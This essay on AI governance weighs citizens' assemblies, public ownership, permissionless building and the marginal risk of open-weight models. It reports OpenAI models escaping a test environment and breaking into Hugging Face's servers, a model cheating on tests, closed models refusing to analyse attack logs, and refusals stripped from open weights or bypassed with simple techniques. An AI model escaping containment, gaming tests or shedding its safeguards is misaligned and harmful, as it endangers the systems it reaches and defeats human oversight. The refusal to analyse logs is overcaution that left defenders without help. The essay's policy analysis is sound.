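Governments can turn a recommendation into a rule more directly. In 2023 Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to introduce Alignment Assemblies, online forums where citizens discuss how to use and regulate AI (TIME's *Audrey Tang*). In March 2024 the ministry and Stanford's lab held a Deliberative Poll on AI and the integrity of online information, with about 450 people recruited through random text messages. Participants favoured stronger duties for online platforms, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify who is advertising. Taiwan might have acted against scam advertisements anyway, but the law did address participants' concerns.

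Several smaller bodies have met since then:

- In Ireland, a jury of 24 people discussed AI in healthcare from September to December 2024. It called for strong legislation, The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported.
- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado debated the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).
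- In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals in an assembly that the university EPFL organised. A survey of 734 people accompanied it (EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)).
- In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day assembly in Edinburgh (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). It was an assembly of stakeholders, which is a different thing from a random sample of citizens.

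All four could only make recommendations, which their organisers had no power to turn into law. No known change in law or company practice has followed from them. A national assembly with a formal link to parliament would be a better test. An Irish parliamentary committee has asked for one twice, most recently in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

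### Has the public ever decided who may build or release a model?

Participatory processes have apparently not decided whether an AI system should be released. The company processes dealt with how a chatbot or agent should behave, and the public ones dealt mostly with how institutions should use or regulate AI. Ovadya and colleagues mention a release decision only as a hypothetical case.

Companies prefer to ask the public about a chatbot's behaviour because changing its manners costs little, while a public vote against a release could cost billions of dollars. An assembly voting on a release would also need to see confidential test results, some of which might help attackers. Neither reason applies to a general rule. Citizens could decide what level of risk should stop any release without seeing the details of a particular model.

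Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from a pool drawn partly from the frontier laboratories. The council would still be governing AI behaviour, but it would have an actual decision to make.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, go further and want a global citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, to help set the speed of development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. All of them would rather share the stag, so each only needs confidence that the rest will stay. On this view,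 laboratories would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang think a representative assembly could provide that trust, whereas evaluators whom the laboratories engage, and who apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds, cannot.

The argument assumes that companies and governments would rather slow down together than win the race alone. Any that would rather win alone will keep racing even when they fully trust the others, so reassurance won't help. The assembly would also need evaluators to tell it what was happening inside American and Chinese laboratories. It could make their findings more credible, but only after both countries had let the evaluators in.

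### Would the public decide well?

The main argument for participation is legitimacy. AI companies make choices that affect people who never agreed to them, and people may accept a decision they dislike more readily if they had an equal chance to shape it. Ovadya and colleagues add that democratic processes can prevent a few people from dominating the rest and draw on knowledge that a small group lacks. In OpenAI's survey, for example, a researcher who read participants' comments noticed that they would want a model to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated analysis had missed.

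Participants chosen by lot are harder to influence through shares, salaries or campaign donations. They could act as a check on both a government that uses its powers against a company it dislikes and a company that underestimates its own model. Lobbyists would still try to influence the participants' briefing, which is probably the weakest point of the process. People who know little about AI can learn a good deal in a few days, but mostly from material that someone else has selected. The best protection is to let opposing experts review the briefing and let participants call their own witnesses.

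Speed is a harder problem, because an assembly that takes months cannot review every new model when companies release several a year. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* argues that some delay may be useful because it gives people time to consider safety. Landemore suggests starting with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce a draft within months, then improving the draft through online discussion and finally through local, national and global assemblies. Anthropic showed that the first step can be quick when its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025.

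However, a week of interviews is not deliberation, and the interviewees were already customers. Landemore also cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 AI models with the World Values Survey, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's and tended to flatten moral differences. A model's summary of humanity's opinions could therefore replace some of them with values from the model. For most decisions, it seems better to give an assembly time to set the rules and have officials apply them quickly.

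Sampling has been a weakness in nearly all of the experiments. Anthropic's experiment screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's survey required participants to read English. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people. Paying participants and recruiting offline would help make samples more representative.

A small assembly gives a poor estimate of public opinion. A truly random sample of 1,000 people estimates a country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points, while a sample of 40 can be off by about 15. Any trust in the assembly's conclusions should therefore rest on the quality of its reasoning.

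Ordinary polls are better at counting opinions but worse at explaining them. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that demand for AI regulation has surged in the United States, but that it remains unclear who should regulate. Frazier thinks polls can give only broad indications. Poll wording can also mislead. In the Global Dialogues surveys, 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, while only 28 per cent thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome (Collective Intelligence Project, *Democracy and AI*). The first figure alone might suggest support for government by AI, but it could equally reflect a low opinion of local politicians.

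The most serious objection, given how little has changed, is that companies use participation as publicity. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that technology companies accused by some of destabilising democracy have funded many of the projects to improve it with AI. Arnstein made the general point with a 1968 French student poster that conjugates "to participate", beginning with "I participate" and ending with "they profit".

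Even a consultation with no power over decisions leaves a record that critics can use. OpenAI published its participants' data and some of the requests it turned down, so outsiders can debate whether it had good reasons for rejecting them. A company that is serious about participation could say in advance which results it will follow and have someone independent report on whether it did.

### Publicly owned and cooperative AI

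The public could also gain power over AI by owning it. An owner can decide what to train, when to release it and what to charge, without first having to persuade a company.

In September 2025 EPFL, ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Researchers at public institutions decided to release it, not Swiss voters, and the citizens who met at EPFL's assembly two months later could only make proposals. Public ownership puts a model under bodies that answer to the public, sometimes very indirectly, and a government that owns a powerful model could also abuse it.

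A cooperative gives its members a more direct say. Transkribus, an AI tool that reads handwritten historical documents, belongs to a European cooperative whose members include archives, libraries and universities. They can vote on how it is run, which puts them near the top of Arnstein's ladder. But some people affected by a cooperative's decisions may not be members, and a cooperative of hospitals might make choices that suit hospitals better than patients.

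Both forms work best where a modest model is enough. Training a frontier model costs far more than most cooperatives or small countries can spend, so they would need to pool their money or adapt someone else's open-weight model. Owning an alternative also gives the public no control over what OpenAI or Anthropic releases. A Swiss hospital can choose Apertus over a commercial model, but someone could still attack the hospital using a more capable one.

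## What does permissionless building allow, and what holds it in check?

Anyone who downloads Apertus can adapt it without asking the Swiss institutions that trained it. Permissionless building would extend that freedom to everyone, including frontier AI companies.

### From the internet to AI

The idea grew out of the early internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to use ARPAnet, the government network that preceded the internet, for commercial profit. The US government opened the internet to commercial use in the early 1990s, and search engines, online shops and social networks followed, none of which needed a regulator's approval. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, credits this freedom for the internet boom and wants to extend it to other technologies.

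Open-source software spread in a similar way. Programmers published their code, and anyone could offer fixes or start a rival version. Linux, an operating system built this way, now runs most web servers and underlies Android phones.

Thierer wants governments to allow a new technology by default and to restrict it only if someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The opposite rule, the precautionary principle, restricts a technology until its developer shows that it is safe.

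Thierer's main argument is that regulation can block benefits no regulator can foresee. People hurt by a product that an official approved will complain, but people who would have been helped by a blocked product never learn what they missed. The ban on commercial use of the internet seemed to do little harm while it lasted, because nobody in 1982 could have listed the businesses it was preventing. Thierer applied the same argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022).

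The internet is good evidence that officials cannot predict benefits, but they are no better at predicting harms. It is also an odd model for a policy of dealing with harms afterwards. American websites needed no permission to launch, and they also faced little liability, because a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. Thierer doubts that today's internet would exist without that law. Full liability for AI developers would be stricter than US policy toward websites has been.

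### Harms that cannot be undone

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. Thierer accepts this and says precaution may make sense for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Governments restrict bazookas and uranium, for example.

The most serious harms people fear from AI meet some of these conditions but not others. If someone used a published model to help make a pandemic virus, the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that it is highly probable or immediate. If a harm had to meet all five conditions, the government could act only when disaster was nearly certain, but if two were enough, it could restrict much of frontier AI. Thierer would decide such cases by weighing costs against benefits, but that requires estimating the probability of harm, which is what the two sides disagree about.

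Precaution can also cause harm, since a rule that delays a dangerous model may delay a vaccine the model would have helped design. But precaution need not mean a ban. A month of safety tests is also a precaution, and it is much easier to bear than a ten-year prohibition. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain treat precaution as hostility to technology.

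### What people do with open weights

At its simplest, permissionless building lets people run a model privately. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

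Many people first shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The smaller copy usually performs a little worse.

People can also fine-tune a model on their own examples, such as a clinic's letters, or combine two fine-tuned versions of the same model by averaging their weights. Access to the weights lets researchers study how a model works, but it also lets people disable the model's safeguards. In 2024 researchers found that refusals in many chat models depend largely on a single pattern of internal activity, and hobbyists soon used the finding to switch refusals off.

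Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. Developers had made over 113,000 models from the Qwen family, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. But about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Most downloads were of small models, and the median had 406 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

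In a survey of more than 950 developers, Mozilla found that 79 per cent used open models. Only 51 per cent had deployed one in a finished product or service, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla also reports that open models account for about a third of real-world AI use but only 4 per cent of the revenue.

That third covers only OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models, according to Business Standard (2026). The figure counts tokens processed by late 2025 and leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but puts the share at 20 per cent. Open models have since gained ground on OpenRouter, and by July 2026 they processed most of its tokens, according to NeuronFeed (2026). The trend on OpenRouter is clear, but OpenRouter's share of all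 AI use is unknown.

Requests on OpenRouter also go to companies that host the models, so much of the recorded use of open weights isn't private. The host could monitor it much as Anthropic monitors Claude.

### Why hobbyists run their own models

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and then closely read more than a hundred of the most discussed threads.

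Members repeatedly cited control as a reason for choosing open models. One complained that a company's unannounced API changes had broken their work, which cannot happen with a copy on one's own disk. Another used a model in therapy and wanted patients' words to stay on a local machine. Members also disliked the safety filters on commercial models and used "uncensored" models for purposes including horror stories and erotic role-play.

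Cost could be a reason for or against running models at home. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. That saves $380, but someone who bought a $3,800 computer to do it would need ten such jobs to break even. Another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models.

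Members also found open models hard to install and generally less capable, especially in languages other than English. They were not much worried about misuse because they thought bad actors would exist with or without open models. Some thought laws against open weights would be pointless once a company had released them.

The study explains why enthusiasts like open models, but it can't show how common each reason is among all users. A bank that runs Qwen to keep its records private would probably not discuss it on Reddit. The threads also end in January 2025, so the complaints about performance predate today's models.

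### What the law and the platforms can do

Criminal law applies to fraud and break-ins regardless of the software used. Legislators have added rules for particular uses of AI, rather than for the models themselves. By spring 2025, 35 American states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

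A software licence can forbid certain uses too. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, cite "badLlama", a version of Meta's model without its safeguards, which plausibly broke Meta's terms. But to enforce them, Meta has to find the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Many developers also choose licences that forbid no purpose. The Open Source Initiative approves only licences of that kind, and it found that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had one.

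Hosting platforms can act faster than courts. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on millions of posts from an offensive section of the forum 4chan, then let bots post its output there. Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model within days, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded. Such moderation makes a harmful model harder to find, which probably stops casual users more than determined ones.

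Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that companies providing access to models are often best placed to stop misuse. This is a good argument for making the hosts of open models watch for abuse, as Anthropic does, but it doesn't apply to a criminal with a private copy.

### A fraud with a modified model

Krikorian (2026) points out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that one developer could build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice hotline from the same open model. The two businesses show when the law can and can't deal with harm afterwards.

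Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to help with fraud. A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the new version to a hosting platform. A gang downloads it, adds a voice-cloning program, and calls American pensioners in their grandchildren's voices. Two hundred people lose $15,000 each, or $3 million in all.

The gang is plainly guilty. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in US federal prison, and the rules on robocalls have covered AI-generated voices since 2024. But the gang may be abroad, and it has no account with the model's developer that investigators could trace. If police catch one gang in twenty and fine it $3 million, gangs lose an average of $150,000 each and keep the rest of the money they stole.

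The hobbyist is easier to find but harder to convict. A prosecutor would generally have to show that the hobbyist meant to help with a fraud, which is difficult because people also want uncensored models for writing horror stories. Advertising the model as a tool for scammers would be strong evidence of that intent. Without such an advertisement, the pensioners could still sue for negligence, but the hobbyist would argue that the gang's crime caused the loss, and may not have $3 million to pay them.

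The platform would probably invoke Section 230, though courts have not settled how that law applies to a downloadable model. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) would also help the platform. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it had used their ordinary services. A platform that kept promoting the model after learning about the gang would be in a weaker position.

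The original developer has the most money, so the pensioners' lawyers would consider suing it next. They could argue that the developer should have expected someone to remove the refusals. The developer would answer that the hobbyist had substantially changed its product. American courts also generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the claim could fail even if everyone agreed that the safeguards were poor. The proposals in Congress to make developers liable for modified models could change this, depending on how they treat the modification.

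The pensioners might therefore recover nothing from anyone who built or shared the model. In Britain, they would have a better chance of getting their money back from their banks. Since October 2024, banks there have generally had to refund up to £85,000 to customers tricked into making a bank transfer. That rule gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, whatever technology the fraudsters use.

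The nurse-advice hotline would be a much easier case. If its modified model told a caller to take a fatal dose of a drug, the family would know which company to sue, and that company would probably have insurance. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and treats a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It covers death and injury but not purely financial loss. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but not a company selling medical advice.

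Liability after harm works well against the hotline because its operator is known, can pay and wants to stay in business. None of this is true of the gang. Liability would not help with a pandemic even if the defendant were known and solvent, because no company could pay for the damage.

### The July 2026 letter

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, whose weights it published later that month. The model performed nearly as well as the best closed models, and US officials began to discuss sanctions and restrictions on Chinese models. The American industry responded with an open letter dated July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mozilla. The number soon rose to 35, the figure in early reports, and reached 235 by August 2, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about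 AI development*.

The letter argues that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or being locked into one provider. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It replies that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a closed company would miss. It asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

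Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that Mozilla signed because it agreed that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. He also disputes the main safety argument for closed models, that their owners can revoke access. He argues that revocation affects only a company's own customers, and that the people Anthropic's chief executive fears "were never customers".

Some of them were, such as the Chinese state-linked group whose Claude accounts Anthropic closed in 2025. Krikorian's point is stronger about what happens next, because an attacker who loses a Claude account can switch to an open model. How much closing the account achieves depends on how much worse that open model is.

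Most signers had a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, as Axios points out. Cloud companies can charge for running models that someone else paid to train. Mozilla has a smaller stake through Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI tools. OpenAI and Google earn money mainly from closed models, so they fit this pattern less well, but both appear on the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Both publish some smaller open models, and signing the letter doesn't commit either company to publishing its best model.

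Anthropic did not sign the letter, and it too has a commercial interest. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, names it among the main American opponents of open models. Anthropic (2026) replied that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It rejected the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology, where defences are slow to build, as the most likely exception.

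Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This requirement is less strict than a ban but stricter than permissionless building allows. If failing a test could stop a release, the requirement would amount to licensing.

### Government support and the right to compute

A year before the letter, the US government had firmly supported open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they could become the standard in business and research around the world. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and it proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. It did not create a legal right to publish, so the administration could reverse the policy without changing any law.

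Montana went further in 2025 with the first state "right to compute" law. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government limits on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" where they infringe rights to property and free expression. This closely follows the strictest test American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, and legislators introduced a similar one in New Hampshire, Pluribus News reported.

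The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* would make it hard for a Montana town to ban residents from running a large model at home. It gives the pensioners' gang no defence, since fraud is not a lawful purpose. It also cannot override a federal licensing law, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it. The Act protects the use of computers and doesn't mention publishing model weights, though a developer could argue that publishing them is a form of expression. Even its supporters accepted that some limits might be needed, and its preamble notes the technology industry's concern that some uses of powerful computing may threaten public health and safety.

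### Openness at the frontier

Companies often release a model openly only when they have a better one to sell. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that making this practice a policy would leave everyone else renting essential technology from a few firms. A hospital that relies on the most capable model needs to test it for hidden faults and adapt it to its own work, and an older open model may not be an adequate substitute.

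The essay proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default. They could restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that they could not reduce more cheaply in another way, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They would also need evidence that made them reasonably confident of the risk, because a large estimate of harm means little if it is mostly guesswork.

But an uncertain estimate of risk can also be too low. The essay judged in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Eight months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills. If restrictions had to wait for confident evidence of risk, a developer could have published such a model before anyone had finished measuring those skills.

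As a partial answer, the essay would let governments, if necessary, require outside evaluations before a frontier release and a record of the developer's reasons for going ahead. This seems a reasonable minimum. It also means that a serious defence of openness at the frontier includes some duties before release, as long as the developer doesn't need anyone else's approval.

### Chips and publishers

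The best open models now need far more hardware than Llama 3.1 405B did. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and NeuronFeed reports that running it takes at least eight servers with eight chips each. At the early 2025 price of about $25,000 for a suitable Nvidia chip, those 64 chips would cost about $1.6 million. A small company can instead pay a host to run K3, but it then has to accept the host's rules and prices.

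Builders also depend on the few companies that can afford to train large models and choose to give them away. Nobel and colleagues explain why open weights give builders less independence than open-source code does. Apple could build its own operating system from other people's published code, but nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data. People can fine-tune the weights they have, but they usually have to wait for the next release to get a much better model.

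Companies that publish their models' weights have their own reasons to continue. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot has too few chips to serve every potential customer, partly because of American export controls, and publishing K3 spreads its influence through other companies' computers. Moonshot might stop publishing weights if it got more chips or decided it needed the revenue. Users could keep K3, but they would have no right to the weights of its successor.

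## How much danger does open release add?

Criminals can keep their copies of K3 too. How much the copies help them depends on what they could already do with older open models, accounts at closed providers and ordinary hacking tools. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what these already make possible.

### How to assess marginal risk

The method most people use comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

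1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, against whom, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much the release would add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too thin to estimate the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology. They traced some disagreements to studies that had covered different steps of the risk assessment under different assumptions. Showing that a model will explain a dangerous technique does not establish marginal risk if a search engine explains it equally well.

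The calculation itself is a subtraction:

marginal risk of model m = H(A + m) − H(A)

Here A is everything that attackers and defenders already have, and H is the expected harm per year. The result can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

In an example with invented numbers, gangs try to break into 1,000 small clinics a year and succeed 100 times, with each break-in costing $1 million. A company then publishes model A, which can automate more of an attack. Gangs now make 1,500 attempts a year, of which 180 would succeed, but software suppliers use the same model to repair flaws, which reduces the successful break-ins to 150. The marginal risk of A is the 50 additional break-ins, or $50 million a year.

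A few months later another company publishes model B, which is slightly better, and the number of break-ins rises to 160. B's marginal risk is only $10 million. If nobody had published A, B's marginal risk would have been $60 million, because it would have included the harm that A added.

Three more companies then publish slightly better models, and each adds another 10 break-ins. The total is now 190, almost twice the original number. Yet every developer after the first can truthfully claim that its model raised the number of break-ins by less than 7 per cent.

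Each of these claims is about whether one company would make clinics safer by holding back one model. A government choosing a rule for all companies needs a different calculation, because its rule would affect the whole series. It should compare the total harm with a fixed starting point, such as the harm in the year before A. Otherwise the least careful developer lowers the standard for everyone who publishes afterwards.

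### How far behind are open models?

The baseline also includes closed models, since attackers may be able to use those. If an open model only matches an earlier closed model, it adds no new capability to the world, but it may give existing capabilities to people whom the closed model's provider would have turned away. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open model matching it.

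yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

lag = D − T

where D is the release date of the open model and T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a widely used index of general ability. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so the best closed model was further ahead than a lag of 3.4 months suggests.

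The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open models lagged closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, and scored an average of 8 points lower. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When closed models improve in sudden jumps, open models can be only a few months behind but much less capable.

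Other estimates cover particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag shrank from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months by July 2026. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open models took to reach earlier closed scores. The results differ even among general measures:

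| Who measured the lag? | When? | For what? | How long was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
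| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A developer can train on public questions, or on others like them, without making the model much better at anything else. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern in programming. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent against Claude Mythos Preview's 90 on a public benchmark, but 42 against 80 on a private one written by CAISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private tests than its developer's report suggested, according to The Decoder's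 *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

The estimated lag also depends on the end date. Lee and Barry counted back from October to the time when closed models scored about as well as Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement in August instead gives a lag of roughly four to five months on the same scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests. About four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the lag for hacking in 2026, but a one-month change isn't good evidence of a trend.

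### When a benchmark gap misleads

Kimi K3 shows that general scores can be very poor predictors of a dangerous skill. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A week after the launch, the British and American testing bodies published a much less flattering result for its cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

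ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The most severe attacks let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

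The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Providers block most requests for attack code, so a model trained partly on American models' answers would have seen plenty of their ordinary programming but little of their hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

Capability tests can also understate what an open model offers an attacker. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to see the most they could do. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on. When CAISI tested safeguards separately, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to build an exploit. GLM-5.2 may therefore be more useful to a criminal despite its lower score.

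### Tests of misuse

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained versions of it to find out the worst that an attacker could do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made one version as capable as they could in biology by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and letting it browse the web. They trained another on hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a test system to find hidden text.

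Both versions did worse than o3, an older closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

OpenAI was testing its own product, which it wanted to release, so outsiders have reason to repeat the work. The comparison with other open models also shares the clinic example's weakness, because gpt-oss looked safer partly as a result of other developers having already published capable models. Still, few tests by outside bodies have been as demanding. AISI, for example, made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models in its July comparison, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate their abilities.

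AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses once someone had given it a way in.

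Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use it at first. The company later published the weights, and the security firm Irregular tested the published model on 13 realistic attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

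A more alarming paper from Anthropic researchers, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models, but Epoch AI has separate evidence of GLM-5.3's capabilities.

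Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a published security fix and work out what was wrong before users receive the update. In Epoch's test of this gap, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks only required a user to visit a malicious website, though a criminal would still have to get people to go there.

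By December, an open model had caught up with one that had been stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with better defences. Neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the October model's weights in November. The earlier Kimi K3 had failed to build a single complete exploit in July, so an estimate of marginal risk in this field can go out of date in a few months.

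The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate. Even accurate answers may not be enough for someone with no laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models or just the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025, but open models have since overtaken many of them.

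### Can safeguards survive release?

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by filtering risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so someone who runs a private copy can leave out the filters and the monitoring. People with access to the weights can also remove the refusals fairly easily.

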